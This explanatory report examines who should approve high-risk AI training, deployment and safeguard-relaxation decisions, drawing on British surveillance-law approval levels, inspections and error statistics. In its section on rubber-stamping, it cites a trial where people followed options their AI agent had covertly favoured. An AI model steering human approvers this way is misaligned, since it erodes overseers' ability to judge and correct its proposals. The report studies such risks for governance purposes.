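# Seniority Thresholds and Sign-Off Chains for High-Risk AI Training and Deployment Decisions

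## Approval levels, sign-off chains and the decisions they govern

An approval level is the rank or office that must consent to a given decision. Most large organisations have them. For example, a shop manager can approve small refunds, but large ones need approval from head office. A sign-off chain consists of several people or bodies that must review or approve a decision before it takes effect.

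Surveillance laws have relied on approval levels for decades because people cannot object when the police or intelligence services watch them in secret. The official with the legal power to approve a covert activity is called the authorising officer. The more a method intrudes on private life, the more senior or independent the approver must be. Under the British Home Office's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, a police superintendent can approve covertly following a suspect around town, but listening in on the suspect's home requires approval from a chief constable and, unless the case is urgent, a judge.

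Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have to decide who approves a large training run or a public release. It is not obvious that the same person should do so once the models become dangerous. For now, these decisions rest with senior figures such as chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and Responsible Scaling Officers, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

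### Why riskier decisions go to a higher rank

In an American wiretap case, judges had to explain why the law reserves some approvals for senior officials. Under a 1968 statute, federal investigators need a court order to tap a telephone, and the Attorney General or a specially designated Assistant Attorney General must first authorise the request. In 1970 the Attorney General's executive assistant approved a request instead. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so and barred the evidence from trial.

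Part of the reasoning was that a senior official sees requests from many offices and can hold them to one standard, while an investigator sees a single case and wants to solve it. The justices wrote of the "mature judgment" of a responsible official, and the Senate committee behind the statute had expected that centralising the decision would keep practices from diverging. The committee also wanted a specific person to be accountable. "Should abuses occur, the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person," its report said. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that every consequential decision at an AI company should have a named person as its owner, rather than a committee or a job title. It adds that the purpose of naming someone is to stop decisions from disappearing into a committee, and that one person should not carry the failure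 of a whole institution.

The remaining reason is friction, because people think twice before making a request that has to go to a busy person at the top. The Supreme Court believed that the rule would prevent some wiretaps that investigators would otherwise have sought and that a judge would "very likely" have allowed. Professor Blakey, who drafted the bill on which the statute drew, had told Congress that there would sometimes be no time to reach the Attorney General, and that losing those cases was "the price we will have to pay".

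Friction is hard to measure because the usual statistic, the refusal rate, is the share of submitted requests that an approver turns down, and it leaves out requests that people decided not to make. An approver who refuses almost nothing may have deterred many weak requests, or may be approving requests without reading them.

Raising the level has a drawback besides delay. Senior people have less time for each case and are further from the facts, so their staff are tempted to decide for them. In *Giordano*, an aide made a decision that was nominally the Attorney General's. The Attorney General was travelling, and the aide, reasoning from past cases that he would have said yes, had the Attorney General's initials put on the memorandum. The papers that went to the judge named an Assistant Attorney General who had not reviewed the request and whose signature someone else in his office had added.

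### Rank, independence and expertise

Asking for someone more senior to review a decision can mean wanting more authority, less bias or more knowledge, and a senior reviewer may not bring all three. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) treats these qualities separately in its notion of "effective challenge", which requires people who challenge a model to have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get something changed. The guidance covers the statistical models that banks use and excludes generative AI, but this notion carries over reasonably well.

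An AI company's chief executive holds the highest rank in the company and has about as large a stake in a launch as anyone. A safety researcher at the company may understand the model's dangers far better but have no power to delay the launch. A judge brought in from outside would have no stake, but might struggle to tell a good safety evaluation from a bad one.

An independent approver has no stake in the outcome, and seniority within the same hierarchy does not provide that independence. The Attorney General heads the department whose investigators want the wiretap. Under the 1968 statute, his approval provides rank and political accountability, and the judge's provides independence. In 1948, Justice Robert Jackson gave the classic explanation of the judge's role, writing that a "neutral and detached magistrate", not an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out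 crime", should weigh the evidence. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* article on search warrants, opens with this passage.

Weaker forms of independence exist inside organisations. Under the British covert surveillance code, authorising officers should not normally approve operations in which they are directly involved, though the code allows exceptions for small organisations, urgency and security. An officer who does approve such an operation should flag it in the records for the next inspector. Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter test for AI companies, saying that someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on a decision going through should challenge it beforehand. A firm that pays its staff partly in its own shares would find this test hard to meet.

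### Recommendation, approval and veto

A decision-maker can ignore a recommendation, but a decision that requires approval cannot take effect without it. A veto is a power to block a decision. If a board does nothing, a release that needs its approval cannot proceed, while one it can only veto goes ahead. A veto is therefore of little use to a board that learns about a release only after launch.

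Much of what is called AI oversight is only advisory. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or publishing as control, and they point out that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Their contrasting example is a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown.

Adding people to a sign-off chain doesn't necessarily make it safer. The covert surveillance code recommends that an application should need approval from only one person in the public authority, the authorising officer, who must give it personally. One plausible argument for this is that when several people sign, each can assume the others have read the file. Under the code, a separate "senior responsible officer" answers for the integrity of the process, the standard of the authorising officers and the reporting of errors, but does not have to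 approve each case.

Britain's surveillance regulator, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), uses both approval before an act and inspection after it. It reviews applications for the most intrusive powers in advance and sends inspectors to check how public authorities have used their powers. An approver sees only the application, which is usually written by the people seeking approval. An inspector can compare many cases, look at what the officers did and notice if an approver never refuses. But inspectors arrive too late to prevent the mistakes they find, which matters most when those mistakes are permanent.

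### What the approver has to decide

Surveillance law requires approvers to decide whether a measure is necessary and proportionate. Under the covert surveillance code, the approving officer must first believe that the activity is necessary on a ground listed in the statute, such as preventing crime. The officer then weighs the intrusion on the target and bystanders against what the operation should achieve. A serious offence alone does not make a measure proportionate, and no measure passes if the police could reasonably get the same information by less intrusive means. Applicants must record which other methods they considered and why they rejected them. They must also make reasonable efforts to include information that weakens their case, since the target is not there to supply it.

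An urgent authorisation is a shortened approval for cases that cannot wait for the full procedure, given by a lower rank or without the outside reviewer. To prevent overuse, the code excludes cases where the officers caused the urgency themselves, for instance by neglecting to apply in time. An urgent authorisation for directed surveillance, the less intrusive kind, also lapses after 72 hours unless an officer renews it. For the most intrusive powers, the safeguard is ratification, in which the normal approver reviews the urgent authorisation after it has taken effect. According to IPCO's *Authorisations*, a judge may then approve the warrant or quash it. Banks have a looser equivalent. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before anyone has validated it, the Federal Reserve guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

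Approval levels and sign-off chains fail if approvers rubber-stamp, meaning they approve without really examining the case. A high approval rate alone cannot prove rubber-stamping, for the reason already given about friction. *Unwarranted Warrants?* has better evidence, because Utah's electronic warrant system logged how long judges kept each application open. Across 33,465 applications between 2017 and 2020, judges approved over 93% on first submission and over 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Allowing for length and complexity, the study estimates that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. It does not conclude that the whole system is a rubber stamp, since some applications went through several revisions before approval. Review times also varied widely between judges, and within one district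 some took seven times as long as their colleagues. Evidently, even independent approvers with legal training do not always review carefully.

AI companies may face a harder version of this problem, because AI agents increasingly prepare the proposals that people approve. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covertly favoured. They suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the queue and counting how many the approvers override, much as American airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. They concede that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

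### The AI decisions that may need sign-off

Pistillo and colleagues reserve the word "authorization" for approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. At an AI company, five kinds of decision may meet that description:

- Starting or continuing a training run. The run creates the capability, so an approver who comes in only at release has missed the chance to prevent it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accordingly has its signatories decide whether to proceed with development, as well as with sale and use, according to whether the risk is acceptable.
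- Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Outsiders see no sign of it, and the model may have privileged access and even the ability to launch training runs that change later systems, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from such use, in DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the law.
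- External release, as a product or as a service that other firms build on. The company can still monitor, restrict or withdraw the model.
- Release of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, and the company cannot call the copies back. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggested that companies could draw a separate red line for this decision.
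- Relaxing a safeguard, such as the monitoring of AI agents at work. It resembles routine maintenance, which makes it easy to leave off the list. Pistillo and colleagues note that one existing taxonomy of AI research tasks, by the research group Epoch AI, covers what to train and what to ship but not whether to loosen monitoring.

Even a complete list of sign-offs omits earlier decisions that may effectively determine whether a release goes ahead before a senior approver sees the papers. There may be hundreds of these decisions, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want records of them too, including which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

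### Capability thresholds and residual risk

To match the approver to the level of danger, most companies use capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own framework requires stronger safeguards. At least twelve companies had published or announced such frameworks by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures in them are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence as testing what the model can do without safeguards, then assessing the residual risk that remains once safeguards are in place. That assessment may take the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Someone then has to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*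 (2026) calls this person the "risk owner", a term it borrows from older safety-critical industries.

The choice of measure affects who decides. If capability alone sets the approval level, every use of a strong model needs top-level approval, however good the safeguards are. If residual risk sets it, the level depends on an estimate of how well the safeguards work, which may come from the team that wants to launch. Capability can be uncertain too. In 2025 several developers could neither confirm nor rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, so an approver may have to decide without knowing whether it has.

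### Why compare AI companies with surveillance agencies

Outsiders know little about how AI companies make these decisions, and least about decisions on internal deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that governance of internal deployment may be largely absent. Published frameworks can be vague about how decisions are made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 25% on disclosure of its governance structure. In its framework, the company promised that "senior decision-makers" would take part but did not specify which bodies.

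Surveillance agencies are also secretive, but their approval rules are set out in public law and graded by the severity of the intrusion, and inspectors have read the files and published their findings for years. Their approvers are in a similar position to those at AI companies, since requests come from colleagues who want to go ahead, the people who would be harmed are absent, and much of the evidence is secret. The comparison is weaker on volume, because a police force makes the same kind of request repeatedly, so inspectors can look for patterns, while an AI company may approve only a handful of major training runs and releases in a year, each for a model that nobody has used before.

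## How British law sets the rank needed for covert surveillance

Two Acts of Parliament contain most of the British rules. The *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) covers following people, bugging their homes and using informants. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers intercepting communications, hacking devices and obtaining phone records.

RIPA leaves many of the ranks to ministerial orders. The main one, *The Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Directed Surveillance and Covert Human Intelligence Sources) Order 2010*, lists for each public authority the rank that can approve surveillance, the purposes the authority may pursue, and sometimes a lower rank for urgent cases. The rank is a minimum, so anyone more senior in the same authority can also approve. The section of RIPA that requires both Houses of Parliament to approve adding an authority to the list does not require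 their approval to change a rank.

The table shows who approves the main powers in England and Wales when a case is not urgent. A Secretary of State is a senior cabinet minister, and a Judicial Commissioner is a serving or former senior judge who works with IPCO.

| Power | Approver in the authority or government | Outside approver | Main purposes allowed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police following or watching someone (directed surveillance) | Superintendent | None | Crime, disorder, national security, public safety, public health, economic well-being | 3 months |
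| A council doing the same | Council manager | Magistrate | Offences with a maximum sentence of at least 6 months; underage sales | 3 months |
| Police informant | Superintendent | None | As for police directed surveillance | 12 months |
| Undercover police officer | Assistant chief constable; chief constable beyond 12 months | Judicial Commissioner beyond 12 months | As for police directed surveillance | 12 months |
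| Police access to phone records (communications data) | None | IPCO official | Serious crime for call and location records; any crime for subscriber details | 1 month |
| Police bugging a home or car (intrusive surveillance) | Chief constable | Judicial Commissioner | Serious crime, national security, economic well-being | 3 months |
| Police hacking a device (equipment interference) | Chief constable | Judicial Commissioner | Mainly serious crime | 6 months |
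| Interception of calls and messages | Secretary of State | Judicial Commissioner | Serious crime, national security, economic well-being | 6 months |
| Interception of a legislator's communications | Secretary of State and prime minister | Judicial Commissioner | As for other interception | 6 months |

Parliament has mostly responded to greater intrusion by requiring a higher-ranking approver, an outside approver or a narrower purpose. Time limits do not get shorter as powers become more intrusive. For example, an interception warrant lasts twice as long as permission to follow someone in the street.

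### From the street to the living room

Directed surveillance can reveal where people go and whom they meet, but much of this happens where others could see it anyway. Surveillance is legally intrusive when it covers what happens inside a home or private vehicle. A chief constable and a judge must then both approve it, and any crime under investigation must be serious. The *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* defines a serious crime as one for which an adult with no record could expect at least three years in prison, or one that involves violence, substantial financial gain or many people acting together.

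Under RIPA, the surveillance cannot start until a Judicial Commissioner is satisfied that there are reasonable grounds for believing it necessary and proportionate, and has told the approving officer so in writing. A Commissioner who refuses must report the findings to the most senior officer responsible, so the chief constable learns of the refusal even if a deputy approved the request. Commissioners serve three-year terms, and removing one requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament except on a few listed grounds. But they can be reappointed, which protects their independence less well than a single long term would.

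Police who want to enter or tamper with property always need a chief constable's approval, and under the code they also need a judge's approval if the property is a home, a hotel bedroom or an office. The required rank can also depend on what information officers are likely to obtain. The approval level for following a suspect rises from superintendent to chief constable if officers are likely to pick up conversations with a lawyer, even if the surveillance itself is the same.

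The intelligence agencies follow a different procedure. Under RIPA, police and other law enforcement bodies must wait for a judge's approval before they bug a home. MI5 needs a warrant from a Secretary of State but no approval from a judge, and the warrant lasts six months instead of three. The Secretary of State is more senior than a chief constable and answers to Parliament, but is part of the government that the agency serves.

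### The same surveillance by a council

Councils can also follow people covertly, for instance to catch fly-tippers or benefit cheats. They face stricter rules than the police, even though their surveillance is no more intrusive. In 2008 Poole council spied on a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Cases like this angered the public and led to a change in the law.

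Since November 2012, under RIPA, a council's authorisation has had no effect until a magistrate approves it. The magistrate must find that there were reasonable grounds when the council manager signed and that they still exist. Councils have no faster route for urgent cases. A separate 2012 order, according to its *Explanatory Note*, lets council officers authorise directed surveillance only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months, or for underage sales of alcohol, tobacco and nicotine products. The code lists littering, dog control and fly-posting as examples of offences below this threshold.

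The approval that British law requires therefore depends on who is asking as well as how intrusive the method is. Councils investigate less serious offences than the police and have less experience of covert work, so it makes sense to give their managers less authority to approve it.

### Informants and undercover officers

Informants and undercover officers obtain information by winning someone's trust, often over months or years. This is arguably more intrusive than a microphone, because the target confides in someone who is secretly working for the police. Yet a superintendent can approve an ordinary informant for twelve months without asking anyone outside the force. RIPA allows renewal only after the approver has considered a review of what the informant was asked to do and what information they provided.

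The rules for undercover police are stricter. They followed an inspectorate's review of the case of Mark Kennedy, an officer who had spent seven years undercover among environmental protesters. Since a 2013 order, an assistant chief constable has had to approve an undercover deployment, and one that runs beyond twelve months needs approval from both a chief constable and a Judicial Commissioner. Tying the approval level to the length of the deployment is sensible when the harm grows with time. Before each renewal, IPCO inspects the operation, writes a report and submits it to a Judicial Commissioner, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Applications to renew rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten a month in 2024.

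Some informants have to commit crimes to keep their cover. Under RIPA, the person authorising this must consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. If the informant is under 18, they must also find exceptional circumstances in which no harm to the child is reasonably foreseeable. A Judicial Commissioner must be notified of the authorisation within seven days but does not approve it in advance. It is hard to see why this should require less outside approval than bugging a car.

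### The double lock and the prime minister

Interception captures the content of private conversations, including what people other than the target say. Under the "double lock", a Secretary of State decides whether to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. Police hacking also needs two approvals, but a chief constable, rather than a minister, decides whether to issue the warrant.

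According to IPCO, the judge reviews the minister's or chief officer's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, and can ask for more information first. The judge does not decide the case entirely afresh. The 2016 Act requires judges to apply the principles that courts use when reviewing government decisions, with enough care to protect privacy. Courts applying those principles often leave ministers some room for judgment, so how much deference the review involves is open to argument. A judge who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads IPCO, to decide the matter, but cannot overrule the refusal.

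Legislators get an additional safeguard, because a government that could read their messages could spy on its opponents and on constituents who write to them in confidence. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a Secretary of State needs the prime minister's approval to issue a warrant to intercept a legislator's communications. If the police want to hack a legislator's phone, the sign-off chain can include four people. Usually, the chief constable needs approval from a Secretary of State, who needs approval from the prime minister, and a Judicial Commissioner reviews the decision. The prime minister adds rank and political accountability but not independence, and may have more to gain from an opponent's messages than anyone else in the chain.

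As first passed, the Act had no substitute for a prime minister who was in hospital or out of reach of a secure line. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added one for interception. Someone whom the prime minister has designated may now approve if two conditions are met:

- The prime minister cannot decide, because of incapacity or because secure communications are unavailable.
- The need for a decision is urgent.

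The substitute must be a Secretary of State other than the one issuing the warrant, so two ministers still have to agree, and the judge's role is unchanged. The first condition is not met just because the prime minister is busy.

### How phone records moved to an independent office

Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Until 2019 the police approved most of their own requests. Under the old code of practice, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a "designated person" granted, renewed and cancelled authorisations. From 2015 this person was expected under the code to be independent of the investigation, but still worked for the authority requesting the data.

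In December 2016, in a challenge brought by Tom Watson, a Labour MP, and others, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court or an independent administrative body should approve access to data that phone companies had to retain, except in urgent cases. It also held that in criminal investigations only serious crime could justify access. In April 2018 the High Court in London found that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 failed on both points and gave the government about six months to amend it. The government gave the power of approval to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and a new body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, began making the decisions in 2019. That body merged into the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) on 1 March 2024.

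The Commissioner delegates the power to decide to IPCO officials called Authorising Individuals. They don't work for the police, though they are neither judges nor particularly senior. Using them makes independent approval possible on a scale that judges could not manage. IPCO authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, the great majority of them for communications data.

The intelligence agencies can still approve their own national security requests, but IPCO decides requests they make solely to fight serious crime. In an urgent case, a senior police officer can approve access for up to three days.

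One weakness of the arrangement is how IPCO is funded. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants that Judicial Commissioners review, also sets IPCO's budget. The budget was £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower answers to the police.

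### What happens when a case cannot wait

A case normally counts as urgent only if waiting for the usual approver would be likely to endanger life or jeopardise the operation. In an urgent case, police who want to follow someone can get a superintendent's spoken approval. If no superintendent can consider the request in time, an inspector can approve it in writing. Neither process involves a judge.

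Bugging a home is more complicated. For a police force outside London, the steps are:

1. The officers go to the chief constable, or to the designated deputy if the chief constable is unavailable. Either can approve by word of mouth.
2. If neither can consider the request in time, RIPA allows an assistant chief constable to approve it in writing.
3. The surveillance can start at once, provided that the approver notifies a Judicial Commissioner as soon as reasonably practicable and explains the urgency.
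4. Under RIPA, a spoken approval lapses after 72 hours unless someone renews it, and so does one from an officer who can act only in urgent cases.
5. A Judicial Commissioner can quash the authorisation, as far back as the moment it was given. Under RIPA, the judge can do so because there were no reasonable grounds for the surveillance, or because there were none for calling it urgent.
6. The officers must then stop, and the judge can order the destruction of records of what they obtained. The order cannot cover records needed for pending court cases, and it takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed.

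A false claim of urgency is enough to quash an authorisation, so the police cannot safely skip the judge merely because their case is strong. But the rules have gaps. RIPA sets no fixed deadline for the judge to examine an urgent authorisation. Whether the 72-hour limit applies depends on who gave the authorisation and how, so on the Act's wording, an urgent authorisation that a chief constable gives in writing lasts the full three months. And if a case becomes urgent while a judge is still considering it, the code lets the approving officer notify the judge of the change and go ahead immediately.

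The rules for interception are tighter. A Secretary of State must still decide personally, even if a senior official signs the warrant, so the approval level does not fall. A Judicial Commissioner must approve or refuse the warrant by the end of the third working day after its issue, and even an approved warrant expires after the fifth working day unless the minister renews it. If the judge refuses, the interception must stop as soon as practicable, and the judge can order the destruction of the material or set conditions on keeping and using it. Under the 2016 Act, a refusal does not affect the lawfulness of earlier interception or of anything that it is not reasonably practicable to stop, whereas under RIPA a judge can quash a bugging authorisation from the start.

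### Following one request upwards

Suppose detectives in an English county force suspect a garage owner of selling guns and first want to follow him. They explain to a superintendent why this is necessary, what else they considered and how much they are likely to learn about his family and customers. If the superintendent approves, the authorisation runs for the standard three months under the code, even if the detectives expect to need only two weeks. The superintendent should set an earlier review and must cancel the authorisation once it is no longer justified.

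The detectives see him meet the same man several times and want his call records. The superintendent cannot approve this, so the request goes to an official at IPCO. The detectives also want to put a tracker on his car. Because this interferes with his property, the chief constable must approve it, but a judge does not have to, since a car is neither a home nor an office.

The tracker shows that the suspect always drives home before a sale, so the detectives ask to put a microphone in his flat. They now have to show that they could not reasonably get the same information by following him and reading his call records. The chief constable agrees, and the detectives wait for written notice that a Judicial Commissioner has approved the microphone. If they learned that a sale was an hour away and could reach neither the chief constable nor the deputy, an assistant chief constable could let them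 start immediately and continue for up to 72 hours.

Finally, they want to listen to his phone calls. A county force cannot apply for an interception warrant, so the National Crime Agency, one of the few bodies that can, applies instead. The Home Secretary must agree to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. Prosecutors can use recordings from the microphone in court but generally cannot use intercepted calls, so the warrant that needs the most senior approval in the case may produce no evidence for the jury.

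The police and the agency could combine the microphone and the interception in a single warrant. The code then applies the higher approval level and the shorter duration to the whole warrant, so the Home Secretary must approve it and it lasts three months. If they no longer need the interception, they must cancel the entire warrant and apply again for the microphone. If the phone belonged to a member of Parliament, the prime minister would also have to approve.

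## What British inspectors found about approvals, errors and urgent cases

In 2024 IPCO carried out 393 inspections of how these rules work in practice, across the 600 or so public authorities that have covert powers. Police and other law enforcement bodies accounted for 157, councils for 84, prisons for 53, and the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence for 36. Four more covered the government departments whose ministers issue warrants, so IPCO examines approvers as well as applicants.

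Inspectors generally interview staff and read a selection of files. In 2024 they visited every undercover police unit in the country, gave each a standard questionnaire, and reviewed the authorisations and risk assessments for selected operations. They examine every case in a few sensitive categories, such as informants under 18 (there were four in 2024). Councils rarely use their powers, so they first submit a written account of their compliance, and IPCO then decides whether to inspect in person or remotely. Outside technology experts join some visits, including those to MI5 and to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

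Inspectors can check approvals only if they see the documents behind them. In November 2023, inspectors at the Foreign Office noticed that some applications to approve acts abroad referred to assessments the inspectors had never seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand over the assessments and offered a summary of the Foreign Secretary's conclusions instead. No authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. He obtained the assessments in September 2024, after a new Foreign Secretary took office and received a formal demand under the Commissioner's legal powers.

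### What counts as an error

Public authorities report most errors themselves, and inspectors find others. Under the legal definitions in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, a "relevant error" is a public authority's failure, of a type listed in a code of practice, to comply with a requirement that Judicial Commissioners oversee. It is a "serious error" if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm. The Commissioner must tell the person affected about a serious error if doing so is in the public interest.

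The threshold for a serious error is high. In 2024 IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors involving communications data and decided that none met the definition. In one, police investigating child grooming questioned people at an address that had no connection with the case. The internet address that led them there was incomplete, and the telecoms company had attached a warning about this to the data. IPCO concluded that the visit had not caused significant harm. A telecoms company's mistake cannot be a serious error, however harmful, because the definition covers only public authorities.

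| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants and authorisations, all powers | 337,615 | 363,656 |
| Communications data authorisations | 319,078 | 345,567 |
| Inspections | 386 | 393 |
| Errors by the intelligence agencies | 222 | 333 |
| Surveillance, informant and hacking errors by police, councils, prisons and other bodies | 131 | 82 |
| Communications data errors by those bodies and telecoms companies | 1,551 | 1,730 |
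| Serious errors | 2 | 0 |

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) gave the total for 2023 as just under 360,000, but IPCO later lowered the figure after finding probable double counting in the authorities' returns. On the corrected figures, use of the powers rose by nearly 8% in 2024. The two serious errors of 2023 concerned the seizure of migrants' phones and a wrongful arrest. In 2025 there were 346,998 communications data authorisations and four serious errors, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

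A rise in errors can be a good sign if it means people are looking harder for them. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, large collections of data mostly about people of no intelligence interest, rose from 43 to 113 in 2024. MI5 had begun to audit the reasons staff gave for searching the datasets, and most of the errors were typing mistakes. The National Crime Agency's figures are more worrying. Its errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47, partly because it had gone looking for old problems, but also because training was poor and staff did not follow guidance. IPCO saw no sign of the rate falling by the end of the year.

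### Why judges refuse so little

Judicial Commissioners refused 13 of the roughly 7,000 requests they considered in 2024. Eight of the refused requests were for hacking devices, three were for keeping material covered by lawyer-client privilege, one was for an interception warrant and one was for a bulk personal dataset.

IPCO attributes the small number of refusals to the quality of the applications. When it published the 2023 report, which also showed few refusals, it called this "indicative of the careful scrutiny public authorities take in preparing applications" and credited the judges with a rigorous approach. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, again described compliance as robust in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

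Critics regard the judges' approval as a rubber stamp. When Parliament debated the 2016 Act, the civil liberties group Liberty and others objected that judges would only review a minister's decision instead of making their own. A low refusal rate does not show whether the critics are right, and it does not count requests that an approver sent back.

IPCO's officials made 320,539 decisions on communications data applications in 2024. They rejected only 65 outright, about one in 5,000, but returned 29,129 for more work, about one in eleven, most often because the applicant had not shown that the request was necessary. Officials who approved everything without reading it would not have returned so many, so IPCO's case is more convincing on this point.

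There is less evidence about the judges. They asked for more information in 93 cases, a little over 1% of the total, and approved most of those once the applicant supplied it or revised the application. In October 2024 IPCO reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and their commitment from 90 days a year to 80, which cut the days available by 23%. IPCO expected no effect on authorisations. In 2024 the judges also carried out 3,265 extra reviews of decisions to target people under an agreement that lets British agencies request data directly from American companies. With those included, each judge would have to handle about ten matters a day, even with no time spent on inspections. That is still far more time per case than judges in Utah typically spent on a search warrant, but some of these files are much more complicated. Logs like Utah's would help to show how thoroughly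 the judges review them.

### Thin reasons and vague limits

Inspectors found good compliance overall in 2024. When they criticised approvals, it was often because the file did not make clear exactly what the approver had allowed.

The worst example came from the prison service, which obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance that year. Its application did not clearly describe the equipment or the planned activity, give the location, or make provision for someone switching the device on by accident. Someone had reportedly briefed the Secretary of State orally, but the code requires these details in writing. IPCO thought that the applicants might have chosen broad wording to keep their options open, and found too little in the application to show that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. A cabinet minister's involvement had not made up for a poor application. Inspectors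 also cannot check what an approver knew if the briefing was oral.

Vagueness is especially risky when an authorisation allows someone to commit crimes. The code on informants calls for clear limits, so that informants know which crimes they may take part in. Some authorisations for undercover officers gave only a general description. Separately, inspectors found that a small number of informants had committed crimes their authorisations did not cover.

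Renewals can also become a formality. Most police forces that run informants authorise some of them to hide their police payments when they claim state benefits, because declaring the money could reveal that they are informants. Inspectors found renewals with no evidence that anyone had gone over the permission and its limits with the informant again. IPCO warned forces against treating these authorisations as "an administrative process only".

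Sometimes the person who approves a decision is too junior. After inspecting the cases of informants under 18, IPCO told forces to make sure that the senior authorising officer made decisions about managing them rather than passing these to lower ranks. In another case, the applicant should have gone to a more senior approver because the operation might have picked up a journalist's confidential material, although it did not. IPCO also found that errors become more likely when experienced authorising officers move on, which matters most in bodies that rarely use their powers.

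### Activity that nobody had approved

Most surveillance errors in 2024 were simple slips. Officers started before the authorisation took effect, carried on after it was cancelled, or did more than it allowed. IPCO expects them to destroy any material they collected in error, unless a court case or another legal duty requires them to keep it.

Surveillance that runs by itself is harder to stop on time. MI5 found that it had failed to cut off access to a covert camera after the authorisation ended. It then checked its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures for too long or MI5 had been slow to cancel the authorisation. An approval with an end date therefore needs a person or software to switch the equipment off.

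In 294 of the 1,730 communications data errors in 2024, staff obtained data without any authority under the 2016 Act. In 207 of these, the mistake lay with the specialists who deal with telecoms companies on investigators' behalf, and whose job is partly to prevent such errors.

People may also fail to realise that they need approval. IPCO uses the term "status drift" for cases in which someone who passes on information gradually becomes an informant in law without the officers dealing with them noticing. The housing ministry also made this mistake, in two operations investigating unsafe cladding on blocks of flats. It hired contractors, who used intermediaries with a false cover story to get information from 17 people who knew the property industry. The ministry was in effect running informants, and it had no procedures for doing so. None of its officials could have approved the work, because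 although RIPA lists the ministry among the bodies that may use informants, the order that sets the approving ranks does not name anyone there. Staff raised concerns in July 2023, after the operations had ended, and the ministry reported itself to IPCO that October.

Agencies can also get data without an authorisation by asking a company to volunteer it. IPCO found that MI5 and GCHQ had done this without regard to a rule in the code of practice against inviting telecoms companies to disclose data in this way. The Commissioner rejected their reading of the rule but accepted that following it strictly would be unworkable. The government removed the rule from the code in June 2025.

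### Urgent cases

According to IPCO's figures, the use of urgent procedures varied considerably between powers in 2024. The figures for directed and intrusive surveillance exclude the intelligence agencies.

| Power | Authorisations | Urgent | Urgent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed surveillance | 5,814 | 499 | 9% |
| Intrusive surveillance | 203 | 9 | 4% |
| Interception | 3,058 | 264 | 9% |
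| Hacking devices | 3,028 | 565 | 19% |

Nearly one in five hacking warrants took effect before a judge had approved them. That may be reasonable if officers often have only a short time to get into a phone, but the numbers are not enough to tell whether officers were too quick to call cases urgent.

The evidence of overuse is better for communications data. Applicants choose a priority for each request. The police handle the most urgent cases themselves, and IPCO aims to decide the next category, Priority 2, within six working hours. The share of requests marked Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label, sometimes in breach of the code, which delayed routine requests. Applicants risk little by claiming urgency unless somebody checks the claims afterwards. After IPCO took up the misuse with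 the police, the share fell to 18% by November.

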